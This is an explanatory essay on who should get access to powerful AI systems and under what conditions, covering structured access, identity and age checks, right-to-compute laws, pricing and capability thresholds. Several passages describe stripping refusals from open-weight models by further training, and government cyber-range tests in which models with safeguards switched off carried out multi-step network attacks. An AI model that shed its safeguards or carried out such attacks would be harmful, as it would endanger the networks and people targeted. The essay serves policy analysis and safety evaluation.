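# Who should have access to powerful AI systems, and on what conditions

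## What access to an AI system is, and what conditions can be put on it

Access to an AI system is the ability of a person or organisation to use it. Most people get it through a chat app such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. They open an account, type a request and read the reply. The model, a large file of numbers that turns the request into a reply, stays on computers the AI company controls. Other users connect their own software to the same models, or download a model and run it themselves.

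An access condition is anything a user must satisfy before or during use, such as a minimum age, a fee, a passport check or a promise not to write malware. The possible conditions depend on the form of access, because a provider can enforce a condition only through something it still controls.

### The forms of access

In a chat app, the provider controls nearly everything. It picks the model, filters inputs and outputs, and can close a user's account. The app also makes the model usable by people who could not set one up themselves. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out that these people include attackers with few technical skills.

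A programming interface, or API, lets a developer's software send requests to the model and receive the answers automatically. The provider still runs the model, so it can authenticate callers, limit how often they call and block them at any time. But it can't see who is using the developer's software. If a firm builds a tutoring app on Claude, for example, Anthropic's contract is with the firm, not the firm's customers. API keys, the long passwords that identify a caller, can also leak.

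An agent is a model with tools such as a browser, a file system, an email account and perhaps a payment card. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), the user decides what access and authority to give an agent, must oversee it in a way that suits the task, and is responsible for its actions and purchases. OpenAI can still cut off access to the model, but how much damage an agent can do depends partly on the permissions the user has set.

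Some users need a version with reduced refusals, which answers sensitive requests that the ordinary version declines. A security team, for example, may have to write an attack to test a defence. The model stays on the provider's servers, but because the provider has given up one safeguard, it will usually want to know who the user is and what the work is for. OpenAI's Daybreak programme, for instance, sorts its users into tiers.

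With open weights, the developer publishes the model files and anyone can download, run and alter them. Nobody can monitor a model that a user runs at home. The developer can remove the files from hosting sites, but not the copies people have already downloaded. Users can also remove the model's refusals through further training. One interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) said that an open system's capabilities are not fixed in the way that ordinary software's are, because people can adapt it to unforeseen ends. That is one person's judgement, though it fits how the technology works.

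The developer's remaining control is the licence. Some licences forbid particular uses, which may restrain companies with lawyers and a reputation to protect. However, *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024), a review of tools for model developers, treats such licences more as a way to establish norms than as binding contracts.

Open weights cost money to run even when the files are free. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, needed at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $200,000 before servers and electricity. For most people, a model of that size was harder to use than a closed model offered through a website. But users can rent computing power, and Solaiman and colleagues note that a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight system, ran on a personal computer. Money and skill therefore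 limit who can use open weights, but not according to what those people intend to do with them.

### Where the idea came from

In 2018, researchers were already distinguishing between running a model for people and giving them the model itself. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) listed "central access licensing models" as a research topic. Companies at the time sold services such as image recognition without showing customers how the system worked. Brundage and colleagues asked whether that arrangement could allow wide use of a capability while reducing misuse, but left the question open. They also questioned whether it would last as computing power, data and expertise spread, a doubt that still applies.

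They also asked whether some research results could be shared only with people and organisations that met certain criteria, such as good information security. Their example was offensive cybersecurity research, which trusted organisations might share to find vulnerabilities. This is close to what is now called vetted access, where the provider or a government first checks who the user is and what they want access for.

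Shevlane (2022) introduced the name "structured access", and a fuller theory of it, in *Structured Access*. AI researchers had mostly been arguing about which code and models to publish and which to hold back. Shevlane objected that no amount of disclosure is right for a tool with both good and bad uses, because people who know too little can't use it at all, while people who know enough can use it for anything. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose remarks were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, so users could either get nothing out of it or find substitute code online and have the full working model.

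Structured access separates the tool from the information. The user operates the model at arm's length, much as a keycard opens certain rooms in a building, and never holds the file. Shevlane divides the necessary controls into two groups:

- *Use controls* govern who uses the system, how, and for what. Some sit in the software, such as filters and the choice of training data. Others are procedural, such as vetting, usage rules, quotas and tiers for different users.
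- *Modification and reproduction controls* stop a user from altering or copying the model to get round the use controls.

Use controls depend on modification controls, because vetting users achieves little if one approved user can post the weights online. OpenAI's GPT-3, a text model from 2020, was an early example of controlled access. Only approved users could access it, and OpenAI sorted uses into those it considered generally safe, those it banned and those it would judge case by case. OpenAI could also change these rules later, which no one can do for weights that have already been released.

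Similar controls are possible for a model on the user's own machine. Researchers have designed models that stop working properly when someone changes the weights, and others that need a secret key. Shevlane thought this approach would be difficult and that hosted services were better suited to structured access.

An obvious objection is that all this concentrates power in AI companies. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and that handing out copies gives each user freedom to use the technology but no say over how others use it. The second point seems right, but it is little comfort while companies alone write the rules.

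Solaiman and colleagues then distinguished release from access, two words that people had been using interchangeably. Release concerns whether a developer makes part of a system available, while access concerns whether someone can actually use it. That depends on resources, technical usability and how useful the system is to them, for example in their own language. A high price or poor performance in Swahili can therefore shut people out even if nobody decided to exclude them.

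### What a system can do, what it may do, and who may use it

Debates about access often treat a system's abilities, its permitted uses and its eligible users as one thing, but they can be set separately. In an example from Shevlane, Google's image service could recognise faces, but Google allowed that feature to work only on a particular set of celebrities and limited which customers could use it. Google could have changed the ability, the permitted use or the eligible users without changing the other two.

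The choice of which setting to change matters because each change burdens different people. Suppose a developer doesn't want its model to diagnose illness. It could remove medical text from the training data, which makes the model worse for everyone with a medical question. It could train the model to refuse, which also frustrates doctors. Or it could vet users and turn away those who want diagnoses, which takes some time from every applicant and requires them to give up some privacy. A capability threshold, the level of ability at which stricter conditions begin, determines when to act but not which of these options to choose.

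The word "licence" is also ambiguous. Most proposals for "AI licensing" would require developers to get a government's permission to build or release a powerful model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a scheme of this kind to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023. A user licence is permission that a person needs to use a system. Cars are regulated in both ways, since the vehicle must meet set standards and drivers must qualify separately.

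A government licence for developers can require a company to test its model and secure the weights, but those requirements don't establish who is using the model. The government could also make checking users a condition of the licence. The licence that comes with open weights is different because it is a set of terms written by the developer and involves no official approval.

### The conditions, and what each should show

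| Condition | What it should show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Means | Skill and intention |
| Age | Maturity | How sensible a particular adult is |
| Identity | Accountability: someone can trace misuse to a person | Whether that person is dangerous |
| Test | Competence | What the person will do with it |
| Background check | Fitness, judged on past conduct | People with no record, or a hidden one |
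| Stated use | Purpose | Whether the statement is true, and stays true |

Someone can be highly competent and still unfit to have access to an AI system. A test of knowledge might help prevent accidents, but it is a poor guard against malice, because a professional hacker would easily pass any test of hacking knowledge.

The conditions also work at different times. A test or a background check applies before use begins. Requiring users to identify themselves works mainly through the possibility of later consequences, so it deters only people who expect someone to check what they did. A stated purpose has to be checked during use as well, which is practical on a hosted service but nearly impossible with downloaded weights.

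Conditions also differ in how strong a proof they require. A user can show age by ticking a box, by letting software estimate it from a selfie, or by producing a passport. Stronger proof is harder to fake, but it requires more personal data and excludes people without the right document. Solaiman and colleagues group age with country of residence as "personal eligibility", and warn that verification raises privacy concerns and varies in reliability. Unlike the other conditions, country of residence shows nothing about the individual, though checking it may keep a provider within sanctions law.

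### What ordinary accounts require in late 2026

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require ChatGPT users to be at least 13, or older where national law says so, and to have a parent's or guardian's permission if under 18. Users must register with accurate information and may not share their accounts. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) set the minimum age at 18 and limit use to supported countries. They also require automated use to go through the API, unless Anthropic explicitly permits it on an ordinary account. Both companies offer free accounts, though paying users get more access.

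Some companies ask for proof of age when they suspect that a user is a minor. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, new users confirm that they are adults. If the company later detects signs of a minor, it disables the account until the user passes an age check by Yoti, an outside firm, using a selfie, an identity document or Yoti's app. OpenAI started predicting users' ages in January 2026, according to 新智元's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*, a Chinese news report from June 2026. It bases the prediction on how old the account is, when and how the person uses it, and the age they gave. Users flagged as minors lose access to some content until they verify their age.

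AI companies can require users to verify their identity. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* tells users that the company occasionally needs a government ID to confirm eligibility and makes no exceptions. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* announced that from July 8, 2026 the company might ask consumers to confirm their age or identity.

The number of people affected is less clear. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), a spokesperson described them as a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned. But Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* also mentions prompts for people who try to use "certain capabilities", and routine integrity checks. This wording gives the company much more discretion over whom to verify than the spokesperson's description does.

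Developers face a few more conditions. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require a customer to pay the fees, in advance if Anthropic asks, and to use the service only in supported countries. The customer must also cooperate with reasonable requests to verify its identity and its use of the service, but the terms don't require Anthropic to check either before the customer starts using it.

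OpenAI puts a gate in front of some models. Singh (2025), in *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models*, reported the start of its "Verified Organisation" status, which it presented as a way to unlock its most advanced models. By OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the current guide, the company may want either or both of these:

- Business verification, which covers the organisation's legal name, address and, on request, registration number, along with its activities or intended use. OpenAI may check these against official records and run a compliance or risk screening.
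- Identity verification, with a physical government ID and sometimes a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation.

An applicant who fails keeps whatever access they already had. One who passes may still need separate approval for a particular model or programme.

The risk screening is the nearest thing here to a background check, and it applies to businesses. For everyone else, access depends mainly on conduct, so an ordinary account is easy to open but can be lost quickly. OpenAI can suspend an account if it determines that the use could cause harm to anyone, and the user can appeal. Anthropic can suspend a commercial customer if it reasonably believes that the customer, or one of the customer's own users, is breaking the rules.

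Neither company's standard terms include a competence test. This matters more for agents than for chat, because OpenAI makes users responsible for overseeing an agent without checking whether they know how.

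## Whether payment and a connection should be enough

Hardly anyone argues that every AI system should be open to every paying customer, but many people defend parts of that position, and together their arguments make a serious case. They argue that using a computer is a liberty that needs no permission, and that AI is becoming necessary for work, learning and speech. They also argue that wide use is how people find out what a system is good for and what is wrong with it, and that whoever can refuse access will make mistakes and sometimes abuse that power.

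### Using a computer as a liberty

Barkley and Chinault, of the Abundance Institute, a US technology policy group, argue that nobody should need permission to use a computer lawfully. They imagine officials telling a family that its home server is too powerful to run without special approval, though the family has harmed no one. They would rather the state punish harmful acts, which laws against fraud and sabotage already cover, than restrict tools.

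Punishment comes only after the harm is done. It works when a court can repair the harm or the threat of being caught deters people, but it works badly against a ransomware gang in a country that won't extradite anyone, and it can't undo a death. Barkley and Chinault accept some precautions in advance, such as risk policies for AI that runs critical infrastructure, so the disagreement is about who has to prove what before a restriction begins.

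In April 2025, Montana put the burden of justifying restrictions on computing on the government. Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), any government action that restricts people's freedom "to privately own or make use of computational resources for lawful purposes" has to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". A compelling interest is one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that the government can't achieve by less restrictive means. The Act's open-ended list of examples includes fighting fraud and protecting people from harmful deepfakes, but not hacking or weapons.

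The law broadly defines computational resources to include hardware, software, machine learning and online services, and government actions to include any "condition, test, permit". If Montana required a licence to use an AI system, the requirement would probably have to meet this standard. However, the operative sentence in Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) also describes such restrictions as infringing rights to property and free expression. A court might have to find an infringement before applying the standard, or it might conclude that the legislature has already found one in every case.

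The standard resembles strict scrutiny, the test US courts use for laws that restrict fundamental rights. Most economic laws face a much weaker test called rational basis review. Appleseed AI's *The Right to Compute*, a newsletter essay in favour of the Act, explains that a judge applying this weaker test can uphold a law for any conceivable reason, even one the lawmakers never considered. Montana's standard requires evidence and consideration of alternatives. That is a good argument for the Act, because a rule about who may use a writing and research tool should be based on more than a guess.

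But the Act does less than its name suggests. It binds only state and local government, so Anthropic can still turn away a customer in Montana, and federal export controls still apply there. The Act is also an ordinary statute, so a later legislature could restrict AI and declare the restriction necessary. A citizen could object that the state constitution already contains a right to compute, as the Act's findings assert, but the courts would have to agree. Cities and state agencies can't override the Act this way, so in practice it may do more to shift power from them to the legislature than to protect individuals.

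### Whether computing is like speech or property

Schmauch's announcement of the Act for Montana's Senate Republicans, *Groundbreaking ‘Right to Compute’ legislation signed into law*, included the line "Computation is speech". That is partly right. *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?*, a 2023 opinion article in Scientific American, notes that US appeals courts have treated computer code as something the First Amendment can protect. But running code is different from writing it. Someone may express ideas in writing the software for a driverless car, but the car isn't expressing anything when it turns left.

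Generative AI is harder to classify because it mostly produces text and images. Supporters of a limit on model size could argue that it restricts computation and affects artists only incidentally. Artists could reply that its main effect is on expression. The answer may depend on the use. Asking Claude to help draft a protest letter is close to speech, but telling an agent to break into a hospital's network is not, even though both requests are typed words.

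Legal writers disagree about how far First Amendment protection goes. Silva, in a Harvard law journal, examines how programmers now build software from other people's code and argues that the usual "code is speech" analysis rests on two outdated premises. *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (Barthold, 2026) argues that most current proposals restrict speech because of its content and would fail strict scrutiny, giving as examples bans on AI companions for minors and sweeping bans on expert advice from AI. Requiring an identity check before someone can use a hacking tool is very different from either ban, but a condition that depends on which questions the model will answer comes closer to regulating content.

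The comparison with property works best for people who run open weights on their own machines. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's computers, so property rights, if anything, support OpenAI's freedom to refuse a user. They would also give OpenAI grounds to object if the state stopped it from serving willing customers, but they wouldn't help someone OpenAI has banned.

No other state seems to have followed Montana by the summer of 2026, despite much interest. The *Right to Compute Act*, a model bill for state lawmakers drafted by ALEC, uses Montana's standard. New Hampshire came closest to passing a similar law. Its House passed a bill in March 2026, but the Senate sent it for further study in May, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026). Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) confirms that the bill did not become law. An earlier proposal to amend New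 Hampshire's constitution, which would have bound the legislature too, failed in the House.

Ohio's bill passed a House committee in June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025), and Barkley and Chinault list South Carolina's as introduced. Idaho's 2025 bill had stalled in committee when Lee and Castro wrote *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations*. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* noted that these bills arrived as large companies were racing to build data centres.

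### Necessity, discovery and distrust

Many people manage without AI, but some would lose a lot if they couldn't use it. About half of US adults use chatbots and about a quarter use them daily, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Epoch AI, a research institute, surveyed Americans in March 2026 and found that half of the employed people who had used AI in the past week used it at least as much for work as for personal tasks. Among those work users, AI had replaced existing tasks for 27% and created new ones for 21%.

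Even if AI becomes as necessary as email, people won't need every kind of it. A student may need a good chatbot to keep up with classmates who have one, but doesn't need a model that finds unknown flaws in banking software to write an essay. Necessity is therefore a strong argument for easy access to ordinary systems, but a weak one for access to specialised versions that refuse fewer requests.

One argument for wide access is that nobody can predict the best uses of a general tool. Barkley and Chinault mention a bakery owner in Japan who wanted to fix a problem at the checkout and inadvertently helped to save cancer patients. An official deciding in advance which purposes deserved a permit would probably not have classed the bakery's project as medical research. Wide use also reveals faults, because millions of people try things that a test team would not.

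However, the people harmed by a discovery may not be the ones who make it. If a model can break into hospitals, it is better to learn this before a break-in happens. A smaller release can reveal some faults first. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos, a model skilled at finding security flaws, to a select group of companies so that they could repair their software before others had the same ability. A limited release is a poor way to find new uses for a model, such as in bakeries, but that search can wait a few months.

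Some evidence suggests that wide release has gone better than people feared. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* reports polls from June and September 2026 that found no detectable rise in the share of US adults experiencing cyber incidents since the launch of Claude Fable 5, a publicly available Anthropic model. But polls of individuals can easily miss attacks on companies, and access to Mythos, a more powerful Anthropic model, was still restricted, so the finding supports releasing Fable more than it supports releasing every model.

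The remaining argument is distrust of whoever controls access. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, gives an example in his May 2026 essay *Cut Off*. If the US National Security Agency knows of software flaws it can use for spying, it would want to find out which of them a new model can detect, and to use those before anyone repairs them. That would give it a reason to delay the model's release that has little to do with protecting the public. Barthold argues more generally that people of any party should dislike the idea of their opponents controlling what AI can say.

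These are good reasons to limit gatekeepers, but companies would still control access if the government didn't. OpenAI and Anthropic already decide which countries they serve and which accounts they close, and Montana's Act doesn't affect those decisions. Letting everyone in also leads to mistakes, because it admits people whom even a brief check would have caught. So distrust of gatekeepers seems to favour narrow conditions, with reasons given and appeals allowed, over no conditions at all.

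Open access is easiest to defend as a default. Anyone who wants a restriction then has to justify it, and restricting an ordinary chatbot should be hard to justify. Some restrictions may still be justified, and Montana's own standard is written on the assumption that some will pass.

### Being left alone and being provided for

*Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues, 2025) argues that the public has a right to share in AI's benefits because developers built AI from texts, images and research that the public produced. Patents and copyrights expire for a similar reason, and public libraries lend to people who can't afford books. The paper also argues that because AI now affects who gets an education or a job, unequal access to it will lead to unequal opportunity.

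A right to compute only requires the government not to obstruct people's computing, so the government can fully respect it even in a town where nobody can afford a computer. A civil right to AI of the kind Crowcroft and colleagues propose entitles people to the service itself, so someone has to supply it and someone has to pay for it.

The Right to Compute Act doesn't help a student in Montana who can't afford a subscription, because no official is blocking the student's access. A right to provision might oblige the state to buy accounts for schools or run a public service. The history of electricity shows how much this difference can matter. By 1930, nearly 90% of urban homes in the US had power but only about 10% of farms did, according to Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots*. Farmers were free to use electricity, but no company would run a line to them, and it took years of federal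 loans to change that.

A right to provision, unlike a right to be left alone, raises the questions of how much use each person gets, which model they get, and who pays when the bill goes up. Crowcroft and colleagues partly answer the first question by proposing a right to a fair ration. They call the right "intergenerational" because they worry that unlimited use would consume energy that later generations need. They would measure consumption and share out capacity by a rule such as max-min fairness, which raises the smallest share before anyone else gets more.

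They expect rationing because they think demand will outrun supply. To illustrate, they suppose that 1.47 billion smartphone users each send 60 AI requests a second, or about 88 billion requests a second altogether. This total assumes that everyone reaches peak use at the same moment, so it is more useful as an illustration of scale than as a forecast.

The argument from public knowledge also has a gap. Even if AI companies owe the public something, they don't necessarily have to repay it by giving everyone an account. Taxing the companies to fund hospitals might settle the debt. Equal opportunity is a better reason for giving everyone access, because it explains why people need the tool itself and not just a share of the money.

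Neither right rules out conditions. Libraries, for example, serve everyone but still require a card. A government could guarantee every citizen a capable chatbot while requiring a check on anyone who wanted a version that writes working attacks. The two rights can also conflict, since forcing a company to serve customers it doesn't want interferes with its freedom.

### What a price selects for

Selling access to anyone who can pay favours people who have more money or expect to make money from what they buy, even though payment feels like the fairest condition because nobody has to judge the customer.

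If a model that is good at breaking into networks cost $500 a month, a fraud gang could treat the fee as a business expense and earn it back from its first victim, while a student who wants to learn network defense might have to do without. Raising the price to keep out criminals would keep out the student first. Requiring payment does add some security, because it makes thousands of throwaway accounts expensive and a card leaves a record. That helps against spam, but much less against a patient attacker with money or a stolen card.

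Most people currently pay nothing for AI. Axios reports that OpenAI has more than 50 million paying subscribers among over 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 6%. The share was about 5% in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*. In the US, the Bank of America Institute's *Not quite mAInstream* (2026) found that about 3% of the bank's households were paying for AI, and CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* cites a figure of about 2% from another bank, PNC. Both banks saw rapid growth in paid use.

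Parks Associates, a market research firm, found a much higher share in the second quarter of 2026, when 22% of consumers in US households with internet said they used a paid version of a generative AI tool. The bank data count payments from household accounts, so they are better for showing who spends their own money. The survey is better for showing who has the paid product, since it may include people whose employers provide a subscription.

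People who pay for AI are richer than average. Among Bank of America's paying households, those earning over $125,000 and younger generations made up the largest share, although spending was growing fastest among those earning $75,000 to $125,000. Consumer Edge, which tracks card spending, found that paid subscriptions had roughly doubled in a year across all income and age groups, led by richer and younger people.

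The gap also varies a lot between services. Epoch AI pooled three surveys from March and April 2026 and compared the household incomes of each service's weekly users, whether they paid or not:

| Service | Users in households under $50,000 | Users in households of $100,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6% | 80% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 15% | 64% |
| ChatGPT | 17% | 60% |
| Google Gemini | 20% | 56% |
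| Grok | 22% | 56% |
| Meta AI | 32% | 37% |
| All US adults | 24% | 50% |

Claude's figures come from only 201 users, but the gap is far too large for the small sample to explain. Price can't fully explain it either, because Claude has a free version. People may choose Claude because of the work they do, and that work may pay well. Employers can also provide access. Ipsos, which ran the polls with Epoch AI, found that a third of people using AI for work had a service from their employer, while half relied entirely on free access or their own subscriptions.

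A woman who pays $40 a month for ChatGPT and Gemini told Michigan Public (2026) that free AI is good enough for most people. She is probably right about looking things up, which Axios gives as the most common use, but this is less likely to be true of long coding or research jobs, where free users run into limits quickly. In 2025, Epoch AI found that free models were usually well behind the best, or came with tight limits on use. Axios adds that many people wouldn't know what to do with a frontier model if they had one, a problem that a free account doesn't solve.

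### Whether roughly equal access will last

Money buys more use and often a better model, but nearly anyone with money can buy access to the models on sale. Leicht predicts that this broad access will end for the most capable models, and gives three reasons that reinforce one another.

For security, developers will give a dangerous new model first to defenders, then to customers they trust, and only later to everyone. They also want to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. Leicht thinks distillation helps explain how companies such as DeepSeek stay only six to nine months behind. If rivals can copy a developer's work in six months, the developer has six months to earn back its costs, so it has a commercial reason to check its customers even if none of them is a criminal.

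The second is computing power. An extra copy of Microsoft Word costs almost nothing, but every answer from a large model occupies expensive chips. Leicht notes that Anthropic was so short of capacity that it was looking for space in other companies' data centres, including one owned by its rival xAI. When capacity runs short, serving a new customer leaves less for existing ones. Developers may then favour whoever can pay most, and the US government may want American firms to be served first.

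Leicht's third reason is government involvement. Once officials help decide who gets a model, they can use access as leverage in disputes about trade or anything else. An ally that has met every security requirement might still lose access because of a dispute over food standards.

Events since May have partly confirmed this. According to Axios, OpenAI first offered its Sol model only to trusted partners and selected organisations, and US export controls took Fable offline worldwide for nearly three weeks in June. OpenAI later released Sol more widely and Fable came back, so the restrictions on these two models have so far only delayed access, while Mythos remained limited to a small group.

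Leicht doesn't want this future. He proposes building more data centres, strengthening defences so that new models are less dangerous to release, and having US allies offer cheap energy to American data centres in return for guaranteed access.

One objection is that last year's capability becomes cheap, so everyone eventually gets it. Leicht accepts that Mythos-level ability might be very cheap within a year, but he argues that Mythos 2 won't be, and that people competing with one another need the best system available, not just a good one. His argument is convincing for a company defending itself against attackers who have the newest model, and falling prices will probably help that company rather little. It is much less convincing for someone learning algebra, who will probably benefit a lot from falling prices because a tutor doesn't get worse when a better one exists elsewhere.

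Falling prices also help attackers. A model that could cause serious harm when it was expensive can still cause that harm when it is cheap, unless defenders have fixed the weaknesses it could exploit in the meantime. Leicht expects them to do this fairly quickly for software flaws and more slowly for biological risks.

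## Capability: when a system is powerful enough to need conditions

If open access is the default, somebody has to work out which systems are powerful enough to be exceptions. A regulator can measure power by counting the computation used to train a system, looking at its scores on general tests, or checking directly whether it can do something dangerous. The first two methods are cheaper and easier to write into law, but they predict harm less well.

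### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It appeals to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training starts. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) explains that the EU's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, set reporting thresholds at 10^26. Both rules concern developers' duties, but a government could use the same thresholds to set conditions for users.

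In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. These included some models that had advanced the frontier of AI, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the figure covers later stages of training as well as the first. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions.

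So a law that relied only on a threshold of 10^26 operations would have missed most of the year's Claude models. The EU's threshold of 10^25 may still catch many of them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publicly that the company had regarded 10^26 as a starting point when it backed SB 53, California's AI safety law, and that it had recommended 10^25 since June. He expected the lower number to affect Anthropic more than most developers, which makes the recommendation more credible.

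Lowering the threshold helps only for a while. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 3.7 × 10^24 in three years, which is below the EU's threshold. Meanwhile, Our World in Data reports that the computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. A fixed threshold can therefore catch more models that are ordinary for their time while missing more dangerous models that were trained efficiently.

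Outsiders also struggle to check the numbers. About half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has the highest estimate, about 9.4 × 10^26. If that is roughly right, most of Anthropic's models that year used less than a ninth as much. A law could force companies to disclose the true figures, but those would still measure only how much computing each model used.

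Toh and Jain conclude that compute should set "a floor, not a ceiling". A very large training run could automatically put a model in a stricter category, but a small training run shouldn't exempt a model from testing. This seems right, because some of the systems that worry people most are small and specialised.

### General benchmarks

Benchmarks measure what a system can do, which is better than measuring what it cost to train. But one test covers only a few skills, so researchers combine many. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* uses several measures, including the Epoch Capabilities Index and the "time horizon" from METR, an independent evaluator. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

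Scores from different tests have to be adjusted before they can be combined. Epoch AI rescales each benchmark so that guessing earns 0 and the best possible score earns 1. On a multiple-choice test with four options, for example, guessing gets 25%, so a raw score of 70% becomes (70 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 60%. Scores also need correcting for faulty questions, which lower the best possible score. The first version of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, had errors in 43% of the questions in its first three tiers. The best possible score was therefore 57%, and a model that got 40% had in effect earned about 70%. That model would have been below a legal threshold of 50% before the correction and above it afterward.

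*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmarks can show which of two models is better but not how much better. A rise from 60% to 65% could be trivial, or it could mean that a model can now finish a job alone.

Ranking systems by score may be enough to set a simple cut-off. A regulator could choose a known system as the line and put conditions on anything that scores higher. But it would still need other evidence that harm begins near that line, and it couldn't sensibly make conditions twice as strict when a score doubles.

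Some researchers look for a smoother measure in training itself. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies pace their development partly by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but noted that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Those are some of the abilities that matter most for a rule about access.

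General scores also mix dangerous skills with harmless ones. A model could raise its score by improving at geometry and French without getting better at breaking into a hospital's computer network. A system that designs proteins might score almost nothing because it can't read the questions.

### Testing for a dangerous ability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests directly whether models can carry out cyberattacks. Some of its tests are short puzzles in which a model has to exploit a weakness to find hidden text. Others use a cyber range, a simulated network of computers, services and weaknesses, where the model has to plan an attack and link many steps together without help.

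By April 2026, the hardest range any model had completed was The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on about 20 machines that AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. But the network was weakly defended and contained a route that AISI had planted for models to find.

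AISI then built Zero Energy, which simulates the network of an invented company doing sensitive commercial research. It had stronger defences and no planted route. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, the range took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on December 1 that two OpenAI models had beaten it:

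| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

This is much better evidence for an access decision than a compute figure, because it identifies a harmful act, shows that the model can do it reliably, and gives a price that an ordinary criminal could afford. The models also formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

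The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a set-up error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended, though no login details. They began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold. Nobody was watching the network and responding, so the result is weak evidence of whether a model could stay hidden. The range was also smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but less to search.

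AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Testing this way helps show what a version with reduced refusals could do, or what someone might get after defeating the safeguards, but not what an ordinary ChatGPT user gets. A regulator would want results with and without the safeguards, because the same model might need strict conditions without them and none with them.

Even with safeguards off, a model's ability depends partly on the tools and token budget it is given. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models process, so a higher limit would probably have produced a better result. Extra software can matter as much. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes how the consultancy Booz Allen ranked models by cyber threat, and how adding one inexpensive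 piece of software wiped out the differences between them. This dependence on tools and budget is one reason AISI treats the Zero Energy result as a minimum. It also means that a capability threshold needs to specify the tools and budget as well as the model.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

A test result becomes a threshold only when somebody decides what result is bad enough. OpenAI does this in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities. For cybersecurity, the highest level is "Critical", and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach it:

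- It can find unknown flaws of every severity and build working attacks on them, in many well-protected critical systems, without human help.
- It can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI has restricted a model before confirming how capable it was. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, the company announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased. It tightened security around the model and paused internal work that didn't meet the new requirements. On September 1 it concluded that Astra was its first model to reach that level. Acting before a capability is confirmed seems sensible when testing takes weeks and a mistake could be serious, but a company that did this for every faint possibility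 would end up restricting almost everything.

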